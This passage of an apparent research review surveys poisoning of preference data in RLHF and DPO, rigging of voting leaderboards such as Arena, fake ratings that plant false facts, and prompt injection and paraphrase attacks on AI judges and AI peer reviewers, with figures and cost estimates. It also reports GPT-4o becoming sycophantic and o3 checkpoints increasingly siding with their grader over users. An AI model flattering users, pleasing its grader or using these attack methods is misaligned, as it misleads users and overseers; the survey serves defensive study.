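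The attackers had also poisoned the earlier supervised fine-tuning data, which seems to have mattered a great deal. Every attack succeeded where the fine-tuned policy already wrote the planted opinion in more than 5.3% of its answers. If the rate were the same for every prompt, a batch of 32 answers at 5.3% would have an 82% chance of containing at least one planted opinion for the reward model to select. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance would be only 3%. Lyu and colleagues measured this same effect as exposure.

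Baumgärtner and colleagues also gave the poisoned policy's answers to a clean reward model, which rarely picked the planted opinion until most of the answers contained it. They therefore suggest taking the data for the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning from different sources, so that one coalition is less likely to poison both.

### Without a reward model in between

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the poisoned pairs contain the attacker's preferred answer, so the policy does not have to generate it on its own.

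In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train and compare 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test they poisoned 3% of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four targets, the increase in mentions ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across models. Larger models were not consistently safer. The average increase was 8 points for the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and 78 for the one with 14 billion parameters, while larger Yi-1.5 models were more resistant than smaller ones.

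Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and concluded that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model. Their own numbers point to something closer to a threshold. For Llama-3-8B and the Tesla attack, they fitted the rate of mentions $f$ to the poisoned share $r$ as

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

This formula gives a rate of about 0.25% when $r$ is 1%, 4.5% when it is 3%, and 79% when it is 5%. The fits are rough, and for one other model the formula predicts only a tenth of the effect measured at 3%. Still, with an exponential curve like this, the first percent of poison has very little effect.

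The choice of trigger can matter more than the share of data poisoned. With 3% poisoned, the Tesla attack on Llama-3-8B had an effect of 5.6 points when the trigger was an everyday question and 96.6 when it was a word that did not fit its surroundings. An odd word is easier for a defender to find, but searching for such words is not a reliable defense. *GREAT* (2025) describes backdoors in RLHF that respond to natural-sounding triggers absent from the poisoned data. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that models that had learned to misbehave when the prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 also did so for 2026 and 2027.

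*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that a small coalition could corrupt a policy. It reports that an attacker can backdoor a DPO-trained policy by poisoning 0.5% of the labels if they pick the most influential pairs, compared with 4% to 5% if they pick pairs at random. The experiments used the same 42,537 pairs as Rando and Tramèr, so 0.5% is again about 212 pairs.

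The result depends on how one measures harm. After a Llama 2 model had trained for five passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its triggered answers at 3.42 on a five-point scale with 0.5% selected poison, and at 2.93 with 5% random poison. A second measure, which used a clean reward model, reversed the order, with scores of 2.46 for the selected poison and 4.26 for the random poison. After only two passes, the selected poison barely changed GPT-4's rating.

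Picking influential pairs also requires access that an insider at the AI company could have, but a hired labeler who sees one pair at a time would not. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean version of the target model on the whole dataset, then used it to rank the pairs. The ranking did not carry over well to other models. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and the list for Llama 2 shared almost nothing with either.

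Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, even when they selected which ones to flip, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Biasing a model's stance on a topic can take a smaller share of poisoned data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), DPO with 10% poisoned pairs gave two models a more negative stance toward AI, and their scores on a standard benchmark still improved. A developer who chose training data by benchmark score could therefore adopt such a dataset.

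### How many labels the theory requires

Experiments can only show that particular attacks succeed or fail. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how many poisoned pairs the best possible attacker would have to add to make a model adopt a chosen policy. They simplify the reward to a weighted sum of features of the answer, with the weights in a list $\omega$ of length $\lVert\omega\rVert$. If training includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, and each answer is a single step, one of their results says that an attacker facing $\bar n$ clean pairs needs at most about

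$$\frac{\lambda \lVert\omega\rVert^2 + 2\bar n \lVert\omega\rVert}{0.28}$$

added pairs, where $\omega$ holds the weights that would produce the attacker's policy. With 40,000 clean pairs and weights of length 1, this comes to roughly 290,000, or seven poisoned pairs for every clean one.

The formula is an upper bound, so this many poisoned pairs are enough, but fewer might also be enough. Later work has nevertheless cited the result as showing that attackers need many poisoned pairs, in proportion to the size of the dataset. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts $\bar n$ from the number of pairs required. They acknowledge that with a large clean dataset this bound can be negative, in which case it rules out nothing.

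The large number comes from the term with $\bar n$, which allows for every clean pair counteracting the poisoned ones. When there are no clean pairs, the bound shrinks to $\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2/0.28$. A trigger that honest labelers never use comes close to that case, because few clean pairs provide information about how the model should behave when the trigger appears. In this simplified setting, the number of poisoned pairs required for a backdoor need not grow with the dataset, while the number required for a general bias should. The difference is less sharp in a real reward model, which uses many of the same features for prompts with and without the trigger.

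Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied attackers who can flip existing labels but not add pairs. They also assume a simplified policy, in which each answer's log-probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Let $v$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other, and $\sigma$ the probability that the model currently assigns to the label. The pair contributes $-\beta(1-\sigma)v$ to the gradient. If someone flips the label, it contributes $\beta\sigma v$. The difference is

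$$\beta\sigma v + \beta(1-\sigma)v = \beta v$$

The effect of a flip doesn't depend on the current state of the model, so each flip pushes training by a fixed amount that the attacker can calculate in advance. The attacker then searches for a set of flips whose pushes add up to the desired total. If features are scaled to length at most 1, no push is longer than $2\beta$, so a total push of length $G$ requires at least $G/(2\beta)$ flipped labels.

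"Efficient" in the title refers to the search. Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general, but one of Yang and colleagues' methods took about a seventh of a millisecond on a small example. The attacks did not use especially few labels. On Reddit data, they flipped 7 of 50 labels (14%) in one test and 10 of 401 (2.5%) in another. The researchers also chose each target by flipping a hidden set of labels and then tested whether their methods could recover that set, so they knew a solution existed. A coalition with its own target might find that no set of flips reaches it. The three researchers used the same property for defense in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), where they reduced the weight of pairs whose flips could do the most harm.

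### Does a fixed number of poisoned labels suffice?

Most of these studies report poison as a share of the data, but in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that larger datasets were no safer when they poisoned language models' initial training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

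They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to its success on Llama.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference labels, and none of the preference experiments described here settles whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned labels or on their share of the dataset. Answering that would require holding the number of poisoned labels constant while adding clean ones. Rando and Tramèr, like Fu and colleagues, instead varied the poisoned share of a fixed-size dataset, so the number and the share rose together.

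It seems plausible that backdooring a reward model takes a near-constant number of poisoned examples. The 212 pairs that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model are close in number to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, though that may be a coincidence, and the simplified theory also supports this. The same seems plausible for DPO, since it also trains directly on the attacker's examples.

A constant number of poisoned labels seems less likely to be enough for a policy trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. If the developer adds clean prompts and keeps the length of training fixed, the trigger appears less often, so the planted behavior has fewer chances to be rewarded. A constant number is implausible for a general bias, because every honest label that bears on the preference counteracts the coalition's labels. The number of poisoned labels needed to create a bias should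 depend on how many honest labels concern its subject.

An attack's success also depends on which examples are poisoned, not just how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the number of poisoned examples, the trigger and the clean data constant while fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B, and changed only which examples were poisoned. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A developer who tests a training process by poisoning randomly chosen examples may therefore underestimate a well-informed attacker.

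### Is a small coalition a practical threat?

Five percent of Rando and Tramèr's dataset is 2,127 labels, which one person could produce in 11 days at an assumed 200 comparisons a day. Five percent of a million labels is 50,000, which would take 25 people two working weeks at the same rate. If the attack needed a fixed number of labels instead of a fixed share, one person could produce enough for either dataset in the same 11 days.

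In one experiment, about 200 poisoned labels damaged a reward model's judgments on prompts containing a trigger, and the attack required no special access to the model. A single labeler who both writes prompts and ranks answers could therefore plausibly do the same. This is a serious weakness if the developer also uses the reward model to filter data or compare models, because the damage can affect those uses without having to survive further training.

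Corrupting a policy through that reward model is much harder. It took several percent of the data, and the most successful attempts to slant the policy also relied on poisoned fine-tuning data. A small group of hired labelers is unlikely to corrupt a policy this way when the dataset is large, unless the developer reuses their prompts. DPO offers less protection, but the evidence that poisoning half a percent of the data is enough comes from an attack that used inside knowledge, and it holds on only one of two measures. A coalition that wants to introduce a general bias needs so many labels that it would hardly be small. Fake accounts could supply those labels more easily where the developer trains on public votes.

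Training on clean data afterward might undo some of the damage, but the evidence is mixed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and DPO on clean pairs then deactivated it. Backdoors were harder to remove in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), where the attacker had poisoned the pretraining data. In a 4-billion-parameter model, one such backdoor worked 16.2% of the time after fine-tuning, 16.4% after DPO and 12.5% after a further round of reinforcement learning, although results varied widely between runs.

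Even without preference labels, whoever supplies the training data can still corrupt the training process. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) planted backdoors with a small amount of poisoned data in a process that checks answers automatically and uses no reward model.

The models in the preference experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers generally used fixed datasets. Large developers may instead collect new labels on their own model's answers during training. That could help an attacker, who could label those answers, or a defender, who could have honest labelers correct a planted behavior once it appears. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

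## Rigged votes and user feedback

Unlike hired labeling, public votes and product ratings are open to anyone, so one person with enough fake accounts can have the same effect as a coordinated group.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-known public comparison is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models, and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts toward the ranking only if the visitor casts it while the names are hidden.

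Arena fits the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers do when they train a reward model, but it scores each language model rather than each answer. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. A high rank is valuable publicity. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the site and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026.

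Because the software fits all the scores together, a vote can affect a model that wasn't in the contest. Suppose model T ranks just below model R, and someone votes for a weak model, C, over R. R has lost a contest it should have won, so its score falls and C's rises. T's score moves much less, so T may pass R.

### Simulated attacks

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this effect in simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. The simulated attacker identified both models in every contest and cast whichever vote most helped the target model against the one ranked just above it. The simpler method of recognizing the target's answers and always voting for them could be used in only about 1% of contests, because Arena had more than 190 models at the time.

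When attackers cast 20,000 rigged votes and always knew which models they were judging, this method raised target models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for the obvious method. In one test, the target gained five or six places without appearing in any new contest. The study's abstract says that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a ranking, but its main experiments used 20,000. A few hundred votes are most likely to be enough when several models have almost the same score.

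Reaching the top of a leaderboard takes more work. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who voted for a chosen model whenever it appeared. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, and the attacker had to submit about 206,000 prompts to get that many contests that included the model. Hiding the models' names did little to prevent this, because a simple classifier that counted the words in an answer could recognize most target models with over 95% accuracy when the attacker chose suitable prompts.

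The number of rigged votes needed also depends on how many votes the site already has. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that in a dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes, many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 rigged ones. The number required grew roughly in proportion to the dataset. Arena's text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, so a similar gain might take up to 100,000 rigged votes. Its code and search rankings have far fewer votes, so they are easier to manipulate.

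Fleisig and colleagues also raised models' ranks without any dishonest votes. In one attack, users ask questions in a language the target handles unusually well and then vote for the better answer. Prompts in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th. In another attack, a developer submits copies of a model that usually loses to the target but often beats the target's rivals. This moved one target from 19th place to 4th. A check for suspicious voters would miss both attacks. Giving groups of similar prompts equal weight should limit the first attack. Fleisig and colleagues cut the largest gain from the second attack from 15 places to 8 by giving more weight to wins by strong models, but this slightly increased the average gain.

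Even without an attack, a few votes can decide which model ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 Arena votes for a small group whose removal would change the leader, and found that removing two votes (0.003%) was enough. Both were losses by the second-ranked model, a version of GPT-4, to a model ranked below 40th, and removing them moved it into first place. The two leaders were nearly tied, so this does not mean that two fake votes could put a weak model in first place. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%).

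### What has happened on the real site

These researchers did not rig the live ranking. In a note in the paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, the platform said that, as of January 2025, it knew of no attempts at manipulation. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no removal of rigged votes between late April and late October 2026. Neither is strong evidence that the ranking has not been rigged, because successful rigging might go unnoticed and the changelog covers only notable updates. People also bet on the ranking, and an anonymous bettor has claimed to have rigged it for profit, but the claim is unproven.

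The better-documented problem is selective reporting of scores based on real votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose which scores to make public. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, luck alone would put the best score about two standard errors above its true value. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, Arena disputed parts of the analysis. It still lets developers test several variants privately, but now marks the released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

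When Yangsibo Huang and colleagues studied Arena, it already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and another test for bots. It is unclear how tightly Arena limits each person's votes today, since its FAQ invites users to cast as many as they like. Arena now shows the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold, which makes a narrow lead easier to recognize. In May 2026 it also began correcting for two biases in a new source of votes, ordinary chats that it converts into contests. According to the changelog, these voters favored the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage when the earlier part of the chat came from a model made by the same company.

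### Planting a false fact with upvotes

A rigged ranking misleads people who choose models, while rigged product feedback can change the model itself if its developer trains on the ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could plant a false fact in a model using only prompts and ratings.

The user cannot write the model's answers, so they prompt the model to produce the false statement. The prompt tells the model to flip a coin and say either that a "wag" is an African jungle animal or that no such species exists. The user gives a thumbs up when the model falsely says the animal exists. Attacks through reward models were limited because the policy rarely produced the planted answer unprompted, and this method avoids that problem.

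Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 examples, 200 of which came from the attack. They used KTO, a training method similar to DPO that learns from single answers rated good or bad instead of pairs. In multiple-choice tests, the share of false answers about invented things such as wags rose from 5% to 51%. It reached 65% when the attack prompts also included the question, such as "What is a wag?" The model's score on a general-knowledge test hardly changed.

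Diluting the attack with clean data offered little protection. In a test with false financial headlines, the model chose the false one 34% of the time before any poisoning and 73% of the time after training on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones. The experiments on hired labelers had left open whether the number of poisoned labels matters more than their share. This result suggests that it does, at least when the clean examples concern other subjects and so do not contradict the false ones.

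The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the number of poisoned examples that worked in multiple choice, it went back to its original answers about invented things and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, planted statements appeared in only 16% of answers. Bad habits were easier to teach than facts. With 200 poisoned examples, the model left out a basic security check in 60% of the programs it wrote. Hillel and colleagues report that the effect with DPO was only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

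They also simulated the feedback logs instead of attacking a commercial product, whose developer might filter ratings before using them. A simple filter could discard ratings from conversations in which the prompt dictates the answer. This would stop the coin-flip prompt, but probably not a user who found a subtler way to get the same statement.

### When honest ratings distort training

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. User ratings contributed to this widely noticed failure, though there was no sign of an attack. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

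The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. In its early assessment, OpenAI also listed fresher data and changes to memory as possible contributors.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began a full rollback on April 28.

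The problem arose partly because OpenAI used similar evidence for training and testing. Its user trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well in them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

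Limiting each user's influence would not have fixed this. If most users slightly prefer flattery, the average rating favors it too, even when every account belongs to a real person and has the same weight. A developer needs a measure of quality that does not depend on what users like in the moment.

### What fake accounts cost

Limits per user do help against one person with many accounts, and their effect can be put in money. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

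$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the attack needs, counting every prompt whether or not a vote follows. $m$ is the most actions one account can take, and $c_{\text{account}}$ is the price of an account. Each action costs $c_{\text{action}}$, and $c_{\text{detector}}$ is the one-time cost of learning to recognize the target model, which they estimate at $440. Without defenses, one account is enough and the other costs are negligible, so the whole attack costs about $440.

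The table applies the formula to the 206,000 prompts needed to move the fifth-ranked model to first. The account prices and caps are illustrative assumptions.

| Price per account | Cap per account | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | None | 1 | $440 |
| $1 | 100 prompts | 2,060 | $2,500 |
| $1 | 10 prompts | 20,600 | $21,040 |
| $5 | 10 prompts | 20,600 | $103,440 |
| $5 | 10 prompts, each of them new | 20,600 | About $556,000 |

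Requiring authentication, such as a phone number, raises the price of an account. Most honest users already have a phone number, so the requirement is little trouble for them, though some may vote differently or leave if they lose their anonymity. Capping the votes per account also raises an attacker's costs, since halving the cap doubles the number of accounts they have to buy. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set its cap at the activity of the median honest user, but half of its honest users would then want to vote more than the cap allows.

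A rate limit is weaker than a permanent cap because it resets. At 10 prompts a day, an attacker willing to wait 100 days needs only 206 accounts. A limit on the total weight of one user's votes does not reset. Users who reach it can keep using the site as much as they like, but their further votes add no influence.

The last row of the table is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the site rejects repeated prompts and that the attacker has to spend $2.20 to train a classifier for each new prompt. But Min and colleagues trained a classifier that correctly identified 161 of 180 answers from three models on the real site, all to prompts outside its training data. A developer promoting its own model can recognize the model's answers even more easily, by recording them or hiding a watermark in them. A wealthy attacker could also pay real people to vote, and their accounts would pass any identity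 check.

Planting a fact would be far cheaper than moving a model up the ranking. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned examples, which would require 20 accounts and $20 if accounts cost $1 and each could submit 10 ratings. If accounts cost $5 and each could submit only one rating, the accounts would still cost only $1,000, while the ranking attack would cost more than $1 million. These figures exclude the attacker's time, and 200 examples may not be enough in a real product. Still, a limit that protects an overall ranking can do very little to prevent manipulation on rare subjects.

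### Votes that have to earn their influence

A developer could give new accounts little weight and increase it as their judgments prove accurate. If an account must make $h$ honest judgments before it can make $m$ that count, an attacker's total work grows by a factor of $1 + h/m$. With $h = 50$ and $m = 10$, each rigged vote requires five honest ones. The attacker can still build a good record and then use it to rig the votes that matter.

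Accuracy is also hard to define when there is no correct answer. A platform could compare each user's votes with everyone else's, but this penalizes honest people with unusual tastes, and attackers can imitate the majority. Min and colleagues found that when their attacker cast about 20% of its votes normally, a test for abnormal voting caught it only 20% of the time, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed publishing a slightly altered ranking to expose attackers who copied it. Larger alterations caught more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

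Another approach is to require agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on the social network X, does this by predicting the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The average rating is $\mu$, and $i_u$ is how generously the user tends to rate. The product $f_u f_n$ is large when the user's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, $i_n$, measures how much people like the note beyond what shared views explain, and the system shows a note only if $i_n$ is high enough. A developer could score AI answers the same way, so that a group of like-minded accounts could not promote an answer on its own.

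The studies of Arena and of product feedback did not test such a rule. The rule would probably make an attack harder, because fake accounts would have to behave like two opposing groups on ordinary questions before agreeing on the target. It also needs many ratings of the same answer, and chatbots rarely collect these because they write a new answer each time. It would not have prevented GPT-4o's sycophancy if people on both sides of most disagreements enjoy flattery.

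### What users know that models do not

User feedback can be manipulated in many ways, but a developer who dropped it and relied on AI judges would lose useful information. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied comments that users make during a conversation, such as pointing out a mistake. They asked models to improve flawed answers with and without these comments. On real conversations, a larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it. For a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

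An AI judge decided whether each problem had been fixed, but on the real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check. The evidence is stronger for a second set of answers, into which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had inserted known errors. On these answers, the judge agreed well with people, and comments raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

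AI judges often failed to recognize when user feedback had improved an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real conversations in which only the answer written with the user's comment had fixed the problem, then asked a strong judge which answer was better. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A developer who relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that user feedback was not worth keeping.

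Written comments also have a security advantage over votes. If a user says that a program deletes the wrong records, the developer can run the program to check, and the number of accounts repeating the complaint doesn't affect the result. With a thumbs down, the developer can check only who sent it and how many others agree. Only some comments are useful for training, though. In the real conversations, a model judged that about 48% of the feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question, while the rest reflected personal wishes, such as wanting a vegan version of a recipe.

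## Answers written to fool AI judges, and panels of judges as a defense

Researchers have measured several ways to fool an AI judge after it has been trained. They have tried to prevent this by filtering answers, repairing the judge, or using several judges instead of one.

### Commands, set phrases and padding

The crudest method, which security researchers call prompt injection, is to put a command to the judge in the answer. A language model reads its instructions and the answer as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence it was only supposed to grade. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this on five judges, with tasks such as comparing chatbot answers and reviewing code. An attack counted as successful if the judge's score moved by at least two points or its choice between two answers changed. A plain command succeeded 30%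 of the time against Claude 3 Opus and 67% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. An automated search that kept rewording the attack raised these rates to 43% and 74%.

An attacker who can run an open model privately can mount a stronger attack by using the model's gradients to choose the inserted text. Al Masoud and colleagues describe one such attack, JudgeDeceiver, which succeeded 89% to 99% of the time against four open models. Text tuned on one of those models also fooled GPT-4 in 79% of cases, so keeping the judge's identity secret is a weak defense.

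The rates in this table come from experiments with different tasks and definitions of success, so they don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Measured effect | Defense tested |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command to the judge | Succeeded 30% to 67% of the time | None separately |
| Command refined by automated search | Succeeded 43% to 74% of the time | Single filters left 58% to 68%, all of them together 42% |
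| Inserted text tuned with gradients | Succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on open models | Three detectors missed 40% to 100% of attacks |
| Short phrase that raises any answer's score | Succeeded up to about 70% of the time | Detecting improbable text worked moderately well |
| Set phrase with no solution after it | Marked correct up to 80% to 90% of the time | Retraining the judge cut this to almost zero |
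| Tuned text followed by long, irrelevant padding | Raised a commercial judge's average scores from about 1.5 to over 6 | Got past the product's own defenses |
| Reworded abstract | Raised AI review scores for 38% of papers | None |

Maloyan tested filters that flag improbable text, commands or inappropriate content. A search-based attack succeeded 74% of the time without a filter, and no filter brought that rate below 58%. A filter for improbable text also fails when the attacker tunes the attack for natural wording, as JudgeDeceiver does.

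Retraining worked much better against set phrases, the flaw an earlier policy had found on its own during training. Researchers cut answers off after their opening words, labeled the fragments incorrect and trained a judge on them. A search through 1.5 million sentences turned up new phrases that worked, so a list of forbidden phrases would not have been enough. A more capable judge isn't necessarily safer either. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, larger judges were more inclined to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the answer.

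How a judge is asked to evaluate answers also affects how easily it can be fooled. Comparisons of two answers are harder to manipulate than absolute scores, because an inserted phrase has to make the attacked answer win whether it comes first or second, rather than just raise one number. Changing the judge's instruction template shifted its resistance to attack by up to 40 percentage points.

An insider could also target those instructions. In one experiment described by Al Masoud and colleagues, small edits to a rubric reduced a judge's accuracy on questions of harm by up to 27.9%, while its results on the usual benchmark stayed good. Independent evaluators rated the edited rubrics higher than the originals, and the bias carried over into models trained with DPO on the judge's labels. Developers should therefore control changes to a rubric as strictly as changes to training data.

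Most of the judges in these tests are old models, and current ones are probably less likely to obey commands written into an answer. Rewording an answer to fool the judge doesn't rely on such commands, and it has worked on models from 2026.

### Rewording that leaves the facts alone

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the abstracts of scientific papers, about 3.5% of the text. In each round, a language model wrote four versions of the abstract, and an AI reviewer scored each version six times. The best version replaced the current abstract for the next round if it scored higher. The search usually tried 20 versions over five rounds, which took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper.

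Li and colleagues then compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the new version. They used three styles of rewording. One kept the meaning exactly, one replaced the abstract with a new one written from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's claims. With the best of the three styles for each paper, the average rating rose for more than 60% of 80 rejected conference papers, and the rise was statistically significant for about 38%. Chance alone would produce significant rises for at most about 15% of the papers, since each style had a 5% chance of a false positive.

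In the successful cases, ratings on a 10-point scale rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These figures leave out the failures, so the average over all papers must be smaller. Still, one point can move a paper from borderline reject to borderline accept. Ratings were easiest to raise for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, with a success rate above 50%.

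Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, although the experiments were the same. This suggests that clearer abstracts don't fully explain the higher scores. By one measure, the fresh abstracts, which worked best, were also slightly less fluent than the originals. The attack was weaker on 20 longer papers from *Nature Communications*, where the abstract was only 1.5% of the text. It succeeded for 20% of them with Gemini and 5% with GPT.

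Searching among paraphrases for one that scores well seems to matter more than paraphrasing itself. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that a plain paraphrase hardly raised scores for papers from five conferences, while paraphrases chosen by a search raised them consistently, even when the attacker did not know which model would review the paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that just asking a language model to rewrite a paper could raise its scores significantly, so a larger rewrite may make up for the lack of a search.

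More searching also produces higher ratings. Li and colleagues used about 17 times the standard search budget on one paper whose rating the standard attack had not significantly raised. The rating had already risen by half a point, and it rose by another point.

### How training turns many answers into one search

Li and colleagues' attack tried about 20 versions of a text, while a policy in training can write millions of answers, each of which is another chance to fool the judge. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, there is a 63% chance that it will accept at least one out of 100.

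*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this effect in safety testing, where a judge decides whether an attack has made a model produce harmful text. Attacks that sampled many answers and kept the one the judge rated most harmful often appeared to succeed only because the judge had flagged harmless text. Across 6,642 answers labeled by people, several safety judges were right little more often than chance. These cases were difficult, however, because people had labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged.

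Repeated sampling alone does not coordinate a policy's answers, but training does. When the judge rewards a bad answer, the update makes similar answers more likely across prompts, so later samples probe the same weakness more closely. This requires no agreement because all the answers come from the same parameters, whereas members of a collusion ring have to find each other, agree on a plan and punish anyone who breaks it.

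The exact solution behind DPO, which multiplies an answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, shows how far this can go. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is junk that the judge accepts for a reward of 1, all other answers earn 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The share of junk in the finished policy is then

$$\frac{0.0001 \times e^{10}}{0.0001 \times e^{10} + 0.9999} \approx 0.69$$

If the other answers had each earned 0.5, the junk would make up only 1.5%. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies exploited flaws only on hard problems, where honest answers earn little. Real training usually doesn't reach the exact solution, and it can miss a rare flaw.

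A policy of this kind is unaware that a judge exists, but a model that can reason about its grader might work out what the grader favors. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which preference it followed. They had first checked the method on models with planted preferences.

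Later versions sided more with the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to training on many different tasks, which strengthens the tendency to follow the grader because doing so earns a high reward under almost any reward function. Earlier research had also found that reasoning about the grader became more common during the same run.

This evidence comes from one training run of an older model, and the researchers supplied the beliefs about the grader. If the tendency is general, though, it weakens any defense that fixes or replaces a judge, because removing one flaw would leave a habit of pleasing the grader that carries over to the next judge.

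### Repairing a reward model from the inside

Developers can inspect a reward model's internals, a defense that conferences don't have with human reviewers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied cases in which a small change to the text reverses a reward model's preference but wouldn't change a person's. The researchers made three kinds of change. They reworded the parts of both answers that most affected the score, attached a warning to the better answer and a reassurance to the worse one, or added a trigger word to the prompt of a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned.

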